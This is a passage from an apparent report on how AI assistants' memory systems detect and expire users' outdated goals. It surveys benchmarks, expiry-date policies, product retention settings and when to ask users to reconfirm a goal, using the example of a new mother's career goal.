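That comparison puts CUPMEM at a disadvantage, since GPT-4o-mini is a much weaker model than Gemini. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested CUPMEM with a stronger model, Qwen3.5-122B, on 60 cases of propagated conflict. In their September 2026 results, it scored 80.6% overall and 75% on ordinary requests. They had rewritten the cases to be about a software agent rejoining a team after an absence, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with the originals, but they suggest that the weak model caused much of the shortfall. CUPMEM also used about two million tokens per case, roughly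 nine times as many as the simpler methods.

If Judith mentions the birth, CUPMEM's second step would probably lead it to her entries about work, exercise and money. That is useful, because an ordinary search for "newborn sleep" would find none of them. But a language model then judges whether her promotion goal is still current during a conversation that has nothing to do with her job. If it wrongly chooses "stale", the goal drops out of later plans and she isn't told. Choosing "unknown" also keeps the assistant from relying on the goal.

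### Checking the reply for old assumptions

An assistant can also look for stale goals in its own draft before sending it. This is difficult because a plan can depend on a goal without mentioning it. A weekend itinerary of Seattle landmarks might be based on the user living in Seattle, or a December timetable with two evening courses on Judith wanting a promotion, without either assumption appearing in the text. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, tested this by asking GPT-5.5 to list the assumptions behind draft replies. It caught the outdated assumption in 88% of replies to direct questions and in all replies to loaded questions, but in only 38% of replies to ordinary requests.

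Their program therefore starts by listing what has changed about the user. It then checks whether the draft fits each new value, and rewrites the draft if it doesn't. In results from August 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 39.5% on *STALE* when it worked from selected excerpts of the history, and 73.6% after this check. On ordinary requests, its scores after the check were 80.5% for same-attribute conflicts and 75.5% for propagated conflicts, well above Gemini 3.1 Pro's in May. A version with the same evidence and number of model calls, but no list of changes, scored 69.2% overall.

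Before accepting a change, the program checks that the user made both remarks and that the second came later. It doesn't check whether the second cancels the first. Sun and He gave it 290 pairs in which the second remark didn't cancel the first, and it accepted all of them. It would also accept "Push me towards promotion" in January followed by "the baby came on Tuesday" in August. The only safeguard is the model that proposes the pairs, which proposed no change in 234 of 237 cases designed to prompt a mistaken one.

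*The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) still gave 55.2% as the best model score on *STALE* in September 2026. Higher figures since May come from models with extra checking or from altered versions of the test. In Xiong and colleagues' team version, for example, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3% on propagated conflicts with the best of the simpler memory methods. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer and larger model, had averaged 46% on the original form of those questions. The team version supplies a record of what changed while the agent was away, which probably explains much of the difference.

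### HorizonBench: preferences that shift after life events

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to Judith's case. It simulates 360 users over six months and records each user's preferences and the links between them, such as how diet affects choice of restaurant. A life event has a 15% chance of changing two to five preferences at once. The simulated user then tells the assistant about the event but not the new preferences.

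In each of the 4,245 questions, the model chooses which of five replies best suits the user now. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies suits the old one. The best of 25 models in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. When models got a changed preference wrong, they picked the reply suited to the old preference more than a third of the time, compared with the 25% expected from picking a wrong reply at random. In a version with at most two weeks between the user's remark and the question, that share rose to 47.7%, so long histories alone don't explain why models pick the old preference so often.

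However, models scored on average only 2.7 percentage points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, and most did badly on both. The comparison with guessing also understates how well the models used the history, because Li and colleagues kept a question only if five models all got it wrong without the history. A similar model that doesn't use the history will tend to repeat those mistakes and score below 20%.

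It is also unclear whether anyone could work out the right answers. In the paper's main example, a restaurant owner liked comforting stories after a breakup. Then she had a fire, won a heritage award and ran for city council, and according to the paper she now prefers step-by-step plans. In the reply marked correct, the assistant tells her to picture the Liberty Bell and gives her a line to recite. When three people judged each question, their majority answer was right on 56% to 64% of questions, only a little better than the best model. Li and colleagues attribute the human errors to real ambiguity and the models' errors to continued reliance on the old preference. But if people often can't tell how an event affected someone's preferences, an assistant that revises a goal based on an event alone will often be wrong too.

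Models may also return to an old preference even when the change is recorded in memory. Sun and He tested 120 of these questions with a memory that explicitly stated each change from the old preference to the new one. The draft replies suited the current preference in 30.8% of cases and the old one in 29%. After the program checked and rewrote the drafts, 45.8% suited the current preference and 20% suited the old one.

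### Penalising old goals and recording the change

Most memory tests reward an answer for containing the right information and ignore any outdated information beside it. Memora, a test that Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, released in April 2026, deducts marks for the outdated part. It simulates ten professionals for up to three months and is one of the few tests to include goals, such as budgets and fitness targets. The score for an answer is

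max(0, *P* − *λ*(1 − *F*))

where *P* is the share of the required current details that the answer includes, *F* is the share of outdated details that it leaves out, and *λ* is the outdated details' share of everything the graders check. If they look for three current details and one outdated one, an answer containing all four scores 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. This is lenient. A weekly plan for Judith that got three goals right and also trained her for a race that was over would keep three-quarters of the marks.

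Even so, the six memory programs in the test lost more points to the penalty as histories grew. Totaled over three kinds of task, each marked out of 100, their losses averaged 18.2 points with a week of history and 29.5 with three months. Uddin and colleagues also examined 25 wrong recommendations from the memory program that did best on that task and traced 16 to outdated entries. In one case it recommended a biography to a reader who had moved on to contemporary fiction. The researchers point out that real users also change their minds without saying so, which would make the task harder.

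*TRANSMEM* (November 2026) stores each change as a separate record, with the old preference, the new one, the type of change, the reason and the date from which the new one applies. If Judith decided in October to retrain as a teacher, one record would show that teaching had replaced the promotion and why, so the model wouldn't have to infer this from two separate entries. With Qwen3.5-27B, the system answered 64.7% of questions correctly on the longer histories of the original PersonaMem test, a modest gain over the best rival's 61.6%.

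*TRANSMEM* waits until several messages point to a possible shift before recording a change, which should keep one odd request from rewriting a preference. It also considers only messages that add something new to a topic the user has raised before. It would probably treat a remark about a newborn as a new topic, and might never compare it with the promotion entry. It would then miss many propagated conflicts, but it would also avoid a false inference about Judith. The design is less suited to goals that end without a replacement, because each record needs a new preference to replace the old one.

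### Simulated users and changes written to be found

Nearly all the users in these tests are simulated. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, July 2026) starts from 2,500 real conversations between people and chatbots, but GPT-5.2 wrote the later conversations in which the users' details change. GPT-5.2 also got the highest score for updating memories, 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the reference answers. Two human annotators agreed with each other at 0.84, so the best model had little room to improve. *CAPTURE* (September 2026), a paper on telling real changes of preference from planted false memories, includes forty real people, but they talked to an assistant over only two or three weeks, and few long-term goals will change in that time.

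*STALE* includes a pair of remarks only if a judge agrees that the second undermines the first, so every test case contains a clue that something has changed. In everyday use, a goal may change without leaving a trace in any conversation. However, *STALE* also leaves out the easy cases in which users say plainly that they have changed their minds. Its scores could therefore be higher or lower than an assistant's success rate in everyday use.

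A more serious gap is that few tests penalise an assistant for dropping a goal that still holds. Every *STALE* scenario contains a change, so a system that is too quick to declare entries outdated loses little. One of Xiong and colleagues' other tests shows that a system with this fault can still score well on accuracy. A software agent rejoined its team, and in half of the cases its memory was still valid. Erasing that memory each time removed all the valid information along with the outdated, yet with Qwen the agent still answered 96.4% of questions correctly, presumably by relying on the team's shared record. Their own method kept 96% of the valid information but scored slightly lower, at 94.3%.

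Sun and He did measure false alarms. An early version of their program found 97.5% of real changes but wrongly declared between 5% and 58% of valid information outdated, depending on the kind of case. The later version found 87.5% of real changes, with false alarms on 0% to 5% of valid information. Even 5% matters when most goals are still current, and Jiang and colleagues found about six steady interests for every fading one. Suppose 10 of a user's 100 entries are out of date. At its highest false-alarm rate, the later version would correctly retire about nine entries and wrongly retire four or five, so about a third of the entries it retired would still be valid. The early version, at its highest rate, would correctly retire about ten and wrongly retire 52.

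*Memory Has Geometry* (2026) proposes testing systems on histories that contain a one-off exception, a project that goes quiet and then resumes, and a real change, so that a system has to tell them apart. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) points out that existing tests don't label how reliable a stored preference is, so they can't show whether a model becomes more careful when a preference becomes doubtful.

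### What the birth shows about Judith's goals

A broken leg makes cycling impossible for a while, even if the user still wants to cycle. Judith could still pursue any of her goals after a birth, and for most of her entries an ordinary remark would be better evidence of a change than the birth.

| Entry | What the birth suggests | Better evidence that the goal has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Run a marathon in October 2026 | Any training in December should allow for her recovery | She asks where to sell her running watch |
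| Push me towards promotion | She has less free time and may be on leave | She asks how to turn down the team leader's job |
| Save for a house deposit | Her spending and the space she needs have probably changed | She asks how to spend the deposit on a year of childcare |
| Eat vegetarian | Almost nothing | She asks for meat dishes for herself, week after week |

An assistant is most likely to go wrong on the promotion entry, because there is a familiar stereotype about what mothers want. In *FinPerMA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found signs of this kind of error in another setting. They gave seven models the histories of simulated investors who lived through market crashes and personal events, and asked about each investor's current preferences. In August 2026, none of the models, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, got more than 47% right. All seven scored 4.5 to 11.2 percentage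 points lower on people who didn't fit their investor type. Reading too much into a single signal was among the three most common mistakes.

These results aren't direct evidence about mothers. Wang and colleagues also based the investors' reactions on rules they wrote, not on observations of real people, so the test can't show how events change anyone's preferences. It does suggest that models assume a person is typical even when the evidence about that person indicates otherwise.

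In Judith's case that would often be a mistake, since broad career goals barely changed among the new parents described earlier. The assistant would also have trouble discovering its error, because once it stops bringing up the promotion, Judith has less reason to discuss it with the assistant, and her silence then looks like confirmation.

The inference can be offensive even when it is right. Judith said what she wanted from her career, and the assistant would be setting that aside because she is a mother. Employers have long made the same assumption about women. An assistant that kept pushing a new father towards promotion but dropped a new mother's goal without telling her would be treating them unequally, and mothers' lower average rating of career success would not excuse it. Developers could test for this by giving the assistant two histories that differ only in whether the user is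 a mother or a father, and comparing the plans.

The threshold formula from the previous section can take the offence into account. With a 12-month half-life, the chance that Judith still wants the promotion came to 0.22 after the birth, below the threshold of 0.6. Suppose that being written off because she is a mother would add 20 to the harm, on the same scale. The benefit of honouring a goal she still holds then rises from 4 to 24, and the threshold falls to 6/(24 + 6), or 0.2, so the assistant should keep the goal. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that counting the offence as well as the wasted evenings can change the decision.

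The assistant could also keep the goal but replace the evening courses with something that fits into a short day, such as listing achievements for Judith's next appraisal. None of CUPMEM's four verdicts allows this, because each applies to a whole entry. If the memory stored the goal separately from the current plan for reaching it, the assistant could change the plan when the baby arrived and leave the goal as Judith had stated it.

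## Giving stored goals an expiry date

An *expiry date* is a time or event after which the assistant stops applying an entry unless the user renews it. With one, Judith's assistant would not have to find out about the baby before dropping an outdated goal. Users can also understand "This lapses in June" more easily than a probability that falls a little every week. The drawback is that the assistant also drops goals people still hold.

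### Race days, fixed lifetimes and events

"Run a marathon in October 2026" includes its own expiry date. Such a goal shouldn't lose weight as it ages, because a race three weeks away matters more to this week's plan than one nine months away. Mullick and Tüzün's system gives deadlines more weight as they approach and drops them once the date has passed. But a goal can outlast its stated date, because organisers postpone races, and someone who meant to save a deposit "by the summer" will probably keep saving if she is a little short in September.

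Most goals have no expiry date, so the software has to supply one. The simplest method gives each kind of entry a fixed lifetime, perhaps six months for a fitness project and three years for a career ambition, counted from the last-confirmed date. Allergies and medicines should not expire.

An event can also end a goal. A user might say "keep pushing me until I hand in my thesis", or "no more evening courses once the baby is born". The assistant still has to notice that the event has happened, but it doesn't have to guess what the event means for the goal, because the user has already said. If Judith asks in June for the evening courses to stop when the baby comes, the assistant can stop them without making assumptions about mothers. She may misjudge how she will feel by then, so she needs an easy way to change the instruction.

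### Six months or two years

Suppose goals have a half-life of 12 months, end at a steady rate, and expire *L* months after the user saves them. The share that still hold on the expiry date is 2^(−*L*/12). The average share of active time for which an entry is stale is

1 − (12 / (*L* ln 2)) × (1 − 2^(−*L*/12))

| Lifetime | Entries that still hold at expiry | Share of active time spent stale |
|---|---|---|
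| 3 months | 84% | 8% |
| 6 months | 71% | 15% |
| 12 months | 50% | 28% |
| 18 months | 35% | 38% |
| 24 months | 25% | 46% |
| 36 months | 13% | 58% |

With a six-month limit, users still want most of the goals that the assistant drops. With a 24-month limit, they still want only a quarter, but the average entry has been out of date for 11 of its 24 months. Extending the limit from six months to 24 adds about eight months of correct use and ten months of out-of-date use per entry.

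The choice between them depends on the stakes. The best lifetime ends when the chance that the goal still holds drops to the threshold given earlier, *C*/(*B* + *C*). With a half-life of *h*, that happens after

*L* = *h* × log₂(1 + *B*/*C*)

The best lifetime for a stored goal is one half-life if the gain from applying a current goal (*B*) equals the loss from applying a stale one (*C*). With the values used earlier for Judith, her promotion entry should last about nine months and her diet entry about 40 months. For a goal with a 12-month half-life, a six-month limit is right only if *C* is about 2.4 times *B*, and a 24-month limit is right if *B* is three times *C*.

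All of this assumes that an expired goal cannot be recovered. If the user can restore it with one tap, dropping a current goal does her much less harm, which makes shorter lifetimes more attractive.

### Why one lifetime for every entry does badly

In the mixture from the earlier section, half the entries have a half-life of three months and the other half have a half-life of ten years. If the assistant drops every goal after 12 months, the short-lived goals are stale for two-thirds of the time they are active, and nearly all the long-lived ones are still valid when it drops them.

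This comparison gives a policy one point for each month the assistant applies a goal that still holds and subtracts one for each month it applies a stale goal. The best single limit is about 12 months, which scores 3.7 points per entry. Separate limits of three months for short-lived goals and ten years for lasting ones score 27.2. That is the maximum for separate limits, because it assumes the assistant knows on the first day which goals will last.

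Mullick and Tüzün ran into a similar problem when ranking entries. They paired cases where an old entry should stay prominent with cases where the system should suppress one. For 99.8% of the 1,566 pairs, no single balance between relevance and recency handled both cases correctly. Their result concerns search scores, but expiry dates are even less precise.

Setting expiry dates by type of goal helps only in part, because one person might take up running for a few weeks in January while another has run for twenty years. A goal that has already lasted tends to last longer, so a new goal could expire soon and each renewal could last longer than the one before. This would separate brief goals from lasting ones without classifying them in advance.

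### Letting software choose the lifetime

Users won't set an expiry date for every entry, so some systems estimate one. *Caching for the Future* (2026) describes a memory system that asks a language model how quickly each entry will go out of date. If the model fails, the system uses a list of keywords instead. An entry containing "today" or "temporary" gets a useful life of two hours, one containing "project" or "meeting" gets 24 hours, how-to instructions get ten days, and nearly everything else gets 45 days. These periods may suit a software agent working through support tickets, but the keyword rules would give a long-term goal such as "my project is to restore the barn by 2030" a useful life of only 24 hours.

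*NeuSymMS* (2026) has the opposite problem. Its production version switches off unused short-term facts after 24 hours, but it stores preferences and instructions as long-term from the start. Judith's "push me towards promotion" is an instruction, so the 24-hour rule presumably wouldn't apply to it.

A language model can make finer distinctions. Chao and colleagues used one to estimate how long a new fact about a user would stay relevant. They instructed the model to calculate the end date if the user gave a duration, to use common sense for a temporary condition, and to choose a date far in the future for something semi-permanent, such as moving to a new city, buying a car or becoming a vegetarian. They asked for the latest plausible date, which suited their purpose of scheduling test questions. Used to set expiry dates, this method would keep goals too long, particularly those that people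 often abandon early, such as a New Year's resolution to become vegetarian.

The wording of an entry often indicates how long it will last, but memory software tends to drop this information. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". In 210 of 381 pairs, the models that wrote the notes changed the first form into the second and left the second unchanged. They never did the reverse. All 11 models in the study showed this one-way loss, as did three memory systems.

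This change in wording affects what a later model does. In a planned test, GLM-5.2 went ahead without checking with the user on 64% of notes that said "works" and 40% of those that said "is working". In the same way, "I'm trying to eat vegetarian" could become "User eats vegetarian", which looks like a goal that needs no expiry date. An assistant should therefore choose the goal's lifetime while it still has the user's own words, or keep those words with the entry, as Panthi and colleagues recommend.

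### What happens to an expired goal

Once a goal expires, the software can delete it, archive it or demote it. An archived goal stays in the store, where the user can find it, but the model doesn't see it when planning her week. The model still sees a demoted goal as background, such as "In January 2026 she wanted a promotion", but it shouldn't steer the answer.

Deleting a stored goal gives the most privacy, but it makes mistakes permanent and destroys information that could help later. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *TSUBASA*, object to memory systems that delete an entry when a newer one conflicts with it, because this erases the user's history and hides what led to the change. Their system instead has a RECONCILE action that combines the two entries in a sentence of the form "The user previously preferred X, but as of [Date], prefers Y". It also converts words like "yesterday" into calendar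 dates before storing them.

The argument is persuasive, but their results don't isolate this action. The full system scored nearly 50% higher than the memory product Mem0 on a test of long conversations, but it also trained the model on each user's history, which may account for much of the lead. Their criticism of Mem0 also doesn't apply to every version. According to *GASim* (2026), the version that stores memories as a network of relationships marks outdated ones as invalid and keeps them.

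RECONCILE also needs a Y, and when a goal merely expires, the assistant has learned nothing new that could serve as one. The most it can truthfully record is "wanted a promotion in January 2026, not confirmed since". ChatGPT's automatic rewriting records more than that. "You went to Singapore in July 2026" is a good guess once July is over, but some people cancel trips, and "You ran a marathon in October 2026" would probably be false for a woman who gave birth in August.

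Archiving is the safest default. Demotion relies on the model to treat an old goal as history, and in the tests described earlier, models often went on using preferences marked as withdrawn. The software can still retrieve an archived goal when the user asks about the past. Its search should allow for inexact dates, since people misremember them. *SodaMem* (2026) gives the example of someone who says "two months ago" about something three months old. Its search ranks an entry higher if the date matches but doesn't require a match.

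### Start and end dates in Zep

Zep, a commercial memory service for AI agents, already has a place to store an expiry date. It can save four timestamps with each fact (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, *Zep*, 2025). Two mark when the fact began and stopped being true, and the other two record when the system added the fact and when it marked the fact as no longer valid.

Suppose Judith says in October that she began training as a teacher in September. If Zep's language model flags this as contradicting the promotion entry, the software sets the end of the promotion goal to September and records October as the date of the change. The old entry stays in the store. Zep's *What Is a Temporal Knowledge Graph?* describes the same policy of invalidating facts without deleting them.

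However, this design doesn't make goals lapse with age. Under the date-extraction prompt, the model must use only dates the user stated, leave the field empty otherwise, and not infer dates from related events. Judith's wish for a promotion would get a start date in January and no end date, and would count as current until something contradicted it.

Recorded dates also have to affect what the model reads. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for ignoring time when it retrieves memories. In the 2025 design, Zep searches by wording, meaning and the links between facts, then gives the model each fact it finds with its date range. The model has to notice when a range has ended. On test questions about changed facts, GPT-4o scored 83.3% with Zep and 78.2% with the whole conversation, but the weaker GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with Zep (74.4% against 76.9%). Rasmussen and colleagues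 suggest that less capable models may struggle to understand the dates. Today's models are much better than either, but software could avoid the problem by removing expired entries before the model sees them.

### Automatic deletion in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Siri

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no documented setting that puts an expiry date on a single stored goal. Their automatic deletion applies mostly to conversations, so whether a goal disappears depends on where the assistant stores it.

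Gemini deletes chats after 18 months by default, but users can choose three months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. If Judith mentioned her promotion only in a chat in January 2026, Gemini should stop using it around July 2027, when that chat is deleted. Each new chat that mentions the promotion has its own 18-month limit, so the privacy setting works roughly like a timer that restarts whenever she brings up the goal. Instructions that a user saves for Gemini don't expire, so if Judith saved the goal as one, it would remain until she deleted it.

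Claude comes closest to giving memory entries an expiry date, but only for some organisations. If an employer has set its own retention period for chats and uses the new version of Claude, Anthropic deletes any memory entry that hasn't been updated for longer than that period. The rule covers entries saved before the employer set the period and applies even while the user has memory paused, but it doesn't cover project memory. Anthropic doesn't describe a way to renew an entry or say whether confirming a goal without changing it counts as an update. People with personal accounts have to delete entries themselves.

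ChatGPT keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them or a workspace policy removes them, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. OpenAI doesn't mention a time limit for saved memories either. Apple's new Siri app lets users keep conversations for 30 days, a year or forever, as Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27* reported during the public beta. Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts on everything* treats "Forever" as the default.

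The companies also offer temporary conversations. Google keeps these for 72 hours. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days, according to *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, and Anthropic keeps them for 30 days by default, according to *Use incognito chats*. Temporary conversations suit a momentary request, such as the vegetarian's request about roast chicken for her father, but don't help with a goal meant to last three months. A temporary chat in ChatGPT can also draw on existing memories if the user allows it, so an out-of-date goal may still affect the answers.

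### Cookie banners and the Do Not Call list

European privacy regulators already expect some recorded choices to lapse. In its 2020 recommendation on cookies, the French regulator CNIL called six months a good period for a website to remember a visitor's choice, whether the visitor accepted or refused. Ireland's regulator also chose six months for a stored consent, while Spain's allows up to 24 months. These periods differ too much to be precise measures of how quickly people change their minds.

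A stored goal is like consent to tracking cookies in that someone makes a choice in a few seconds, forgets about it, and remains subject to it for months. But when consent expires, the website has to stop tracking the visitor, which protects her, whereas a user whose goal expires loses help she asked for. Many people also click whatever makes a cookie banner go away, and if users renew their goals the same way, the renewals will be poor evidence of what they want.

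The US National Do Not Call Registry is a closer match, because it records something that people want for their own benefit. When it opened in 2003, registrations lasted five years, but Congress made them permanent in 2008, before the first ones expired. Supporters argued that people shouldn't have to remember to sign up again. Few people come to want sales calls, and an unneeded registration does them little harm, so the formula above would also give these entries a very long lifetime. Judith is more likely to stop wanting her promotion, and an outdated record of that goal would do her more harm.

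### Telling the user, and making renewal easy

The strongest case against expiry dates is that the user may not know a goal has expired. Judith could believe her assistant was still helping her towards a promotion months after it had stopped. With a 12-month half-life and a six-month limit, there is a 71% chance that she would still hold the goal when the assistant dropped it without telling her.

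The assistant could tell the user when it leaves out an expired goal. For example, a line under a plan written in December could read "This plan leaves out your promotion, which you last mentioned in January", with a button to restore the goal. The line needs no answer, so the user can ignore it if she has moved on. If every entry triggered a notice on its expiry date, a user with 100 entries that each last six months would get about 200 notices a year. Showing a notice only when the missing goal would have changed the reply should produce far fewer, and each would arrive when the user could judge whether the goal mattered.

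Some expiry notices would be cruel, such as "Your goal of having a baby by 2027 has expired." For goals like that, an assistant could skip the notice and move the entry to an archive that the user can open when she likes, accepting that she may not notice the change.

Users may also choose the wrong lifetime for a goal. People tend to overestimate how long they will want what they want now, so many will choose "forever" if the software offers it. The assistant can respect that choice by never deleting the goal, while still checking from time to time whether it is current. For everyone else, a sensible default will probably work better than an empty date field. A poor choice does little damage if the software archives expired goals and lets users restore them with one tap, but it can do a lot if the software deletes them.

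Renewals would also give companies data on how long to keep goals before they expire. If users restore nearly every expired career goal, the limit for career goals is too short. A low renewal rate is harder to interpret, because some people will have dropped the goal and others will have missed the notice.

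## Asking the user whether a goal still holds

An assistant that doubts a stored goal can ask the user whether it still holds, which is called *reconfirmation*. The assistant then doesn't have to guess what a baby means for Judith's career. She can say in a few seconds whether her goal still holds, whereas the half-life model could only give a probability of 0.53. But every question interrupts her, and some people say yes without thinking.

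### When a question is worth its cost

Let *k* be what a question costs the user in time and irritation. *B* is again the gain from applying a goal she still holds, *C* the loss from applying a stale one, and *p* the chance that the goal holds. An assistant that doesn't ask can apply the goal, which yields *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average, or leave it out, which yields 0. If it asks and she answers truthfully, it applies the goal only when she still holds it, which yields *pB*. The answer is therefore worth

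*pB* − max(0, *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*) = min(*pB*, (1 − *p*)*C*)

If the assistant would otherwise have left the goal out, the answer saves the *pB* it would have missed. If it would have applied the goal, the answer saves the expected harm, (1 − *p*)*C*. The question is worth asking when the smaller of these exceeds *k*, or

*k*/*B* < *p* < 1 − *k*/*C*

With the earlier values for Judith's promotion (*B* = 4 and *C* = 6) and a penalty of 1 for asking, the assistant should ask when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.83. It should apply the goal without asking above that range and leave the goal out below it. At *p* = 0.53, the answer is worth 2.12, so asking gives her a net gain of 1.12.

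| Entry | *p* | *B* | *C* | Worth of a truthful answer | Gain after a cost of 1 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion, before the assistant hears of the birth | 0.53 | 4 | 6 | 2.12 | 1.12 | Ask |
| Promotion, after it hears | 0.22 | 4 | 6 | 0.88 | −0.12 | Leave out |
| The same, counting the offence of writing her off as a mother | 0.22 | 24 | 6 | 4.68 | 3.68 | Ask |
| Eat vegetarian | 0.53 | 9 | 1 | 0.47 | −0.53 | Apply |

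In the third row, the earlier calculation favoured keeping the goal over dropping it, but only just. Asking does much better than either.

Asking about the diet is not justified at any value of *p*. An answer is worth most when *p* is at the threshold for applying the goal, and for the diet that maximum, *BC*/(*B* + *C*), is only 0.9. Asking about a nut allergy is not justified either. Even an important entry may not be worth asking about if applying it needlessly does little harm.

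Software designers have long considered when a program should act, ask or do nothing. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability and the benefits and drawbacks of each option, it opened the calendar, asked the user or did nothing. In one version, an animated character asked the question and, if nobody answered, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. An assistant that asks whether a goal still holds should be as easy to ignore, and it shouldn't treat silence as a yes or a no.

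The example values are for one weekly plan, but one answer can inform several. An answer used for four plans would be worth roughly four times as much, and the range of *p* in which asking is worthwhile would widen to between 0.06 and 0.96 if the burden of the question stayed at 1 in total. With a 12-month half-life, *p* would fall back into that range about three weeks after each confirmation. Few people would put up with a question about every goal every three weeks, so the burden of each question must rise as the assistant asks more often.

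The gain *B* isn't certain either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT questions, one written with their stored memories and one without. When the model had instructions to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. Telling the model to use memories more aggressively widened the gap, to 34.6% against 49.3%. If help with the promotion were worth 2 to Judith instead of 4, asking her the question at *p* = 0.53 would gain her only 0.06.

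### People who say yes by reflex

Suppose that a share *r* of the users whose goal is stale say yes anyway. At *p* = 0.53, the gain from asking becomes

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*rC* − *k* = 1.12 − 2.82*r*

This reaches zero when *r* is about 0.40. Beyond that point, the user's answer would still be informative, but not enough to justify interrupting her, so the assistant would do better to leave the promotion out without asking. If it has already asked, though, it should still act on a yes. Even with *r* at 0.40, a yes raises the chance that she holds the goal from 0.53 to 0.74, which is above the threshold of 0.6.

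Survey researchers have a similar problem. Panel surveys question the same people every year or so, and many remind them of their last answer before asking about the present. In *Is that still the same?*, Jäckle and Eckman (2016) tested whether such reminders lead people to falsely confirm old answers. People might agree out of habit, or learn that reporting no change lets them skip follow-up questions. The researchers randomly varied the wording in British and German surveys and checked some of the German answers against official records of jobs and unemployment benefits.

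They found no sign that people said yes regardless of the question, or reported no change to shorten the interview. But they cite two earlier surveys that showed some participants an incorrect version of their previous answer, and most of those participants did not correct it. If most users with a stale goal also failed to correct it, *r* would be above 0.40 and Judith's question would do more harm than good.

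Those participants weren't a random sample, and a wrong survey answer had no consequences for them, whereas a careless yes could fill Judith's evenings with courses. On the other hand, people generally know whether they have a job, but they may be unsure whether they still want a promotion, so it's easy for them to accept the stored answer.

A company could estimate how many users agree reflexively by asking one random group "Do you still want this?" and another "Has this changed?" Suppose 80% say yes to the first question and 35% say yes to the second. If nobody answered reflexively, the two shares should add up to 100%. They add up to 115%, which suggests that about 15% of people would say yes to whichever question they were asked.

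### "Still true?", an open question or a choice

Jäckle and Eckman concluded that a reminder followed by "Is that still the case?" gave the most accurate answers overall. They also report an earlier finding that "Has that changed?" led more people to say yes in face-to-face interviews, but many of them then described the same situation as before. So a reasonable default for a single goal is "In January you wanted a promotion. Is that still the case?"

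Small changes to that wording could spoil it. In recordings of another survey, interviewers often turned the question into a statement, which invites agreement. An assistant that writes "You're still going for promotion, so I've added two courses" makes the same mistake. Saying no should also be as easy as saying yes, because users may learn to say yes if every no leads to three questions about what they want instead.

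An open question, such as "What are you working towards at the moment?", doesn't suggest an answer. But people may describe the same job differently the second time or leave something out, which makes them appear to change more than they do. Panel surveys adopted reminders of earlier answers for this reason. If Judith answers "getting some sleep", the assistant has learned little about her career, and it would be wrong to delete her goal of a promotion because she didn't mention it.

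Asking the user to choose among current goals suits a plan in which several goals compete for time. The assistant could ask Judith which of these should get time this month: the promotion, the house deposit, shorter working hours, something else or nothing new. Her answer would show her priorities, which saying yes to each goal separately would not. The list needs an option for keeping a goal but pausing work on it, and no option should be selected in advance. Jäckle and Eckman cite research in which people choosing between alternatives thought of arguments for the default first and came up with fewer arguments against it.

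### Advance directives

An *advance directive* is a document in which a person states what medical care she would want if she became too ill to say. It is the best-studied case of a stored wish that someone else may apply years later. The National Academies' *Clinician-Patient Communication and Advance Care Planning* describes the legal documents as disappointing on their own. It also describes newer approaches that replace the single form with discussions over a person's life.

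Systematic reviews differ on how long end-of-life wishes last. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 24 studies with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 later studies covering 5,711 patients. In 10 of those studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences.

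Part of the disagreement comes from different counting methods. Some figures in the earlier review are shares of all preferences, while Murali and colleagues counted patients who changed at least once. They also used the highest figure when a study gave several. A patient who changes one preference out of ten has kept 90% but still counts as having changed.

The later review also included studies with more interviews. Among the better studies, the share of patients whose answers changed rose by about 7 percentage points with each additional interview. Murali and colleagues take this as a sign that infrequent checks miss real changes. But random error would produce the same pattern. Suppose patients choose between two options, never change their minds and give the wrong answer 10% of the time. Then 18% of them would appear to have changed their minds after two interviews, and 52% after seven.

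Some changes come quickly. In *The stability of treatment preferences among patients with advanced cancer*, Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues (2019) asked 104 patients each month whether they would rather extend their lives or relieve pain. After one month, 19% had changed their answer, in roughly equal numbers each way. Over one to three months, 32% changed at least once, including one patient who switched at every interview.

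Murali and colleagues found that changes in preferences were associated with patients' health, emotional state and understanding of their prognosis. None of the studies that looked at age or sex found a link. In one study, patients who had no clear preference at the start were the most likely to change. Auriemma and colleagues had found more stable preferences among people who had taken part in care planning, but in the later review, planning discussions between interviews made no clear difference. Reviewing patients' wishes keeps the record up to date, but there is little evidence that it makes those wishes more stable.

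### Whether people notice that they have changed

People may be poor judges of whether their wishes have changed. In *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018) followed 5,726 Dutch people with advance directives for six years. Every 18 months, those who had been through a life event, such as an illness or a death in the family, said whether it had changed their views. About 97% said their views were the same or stronger, and at most 1.6% said their views had changed.

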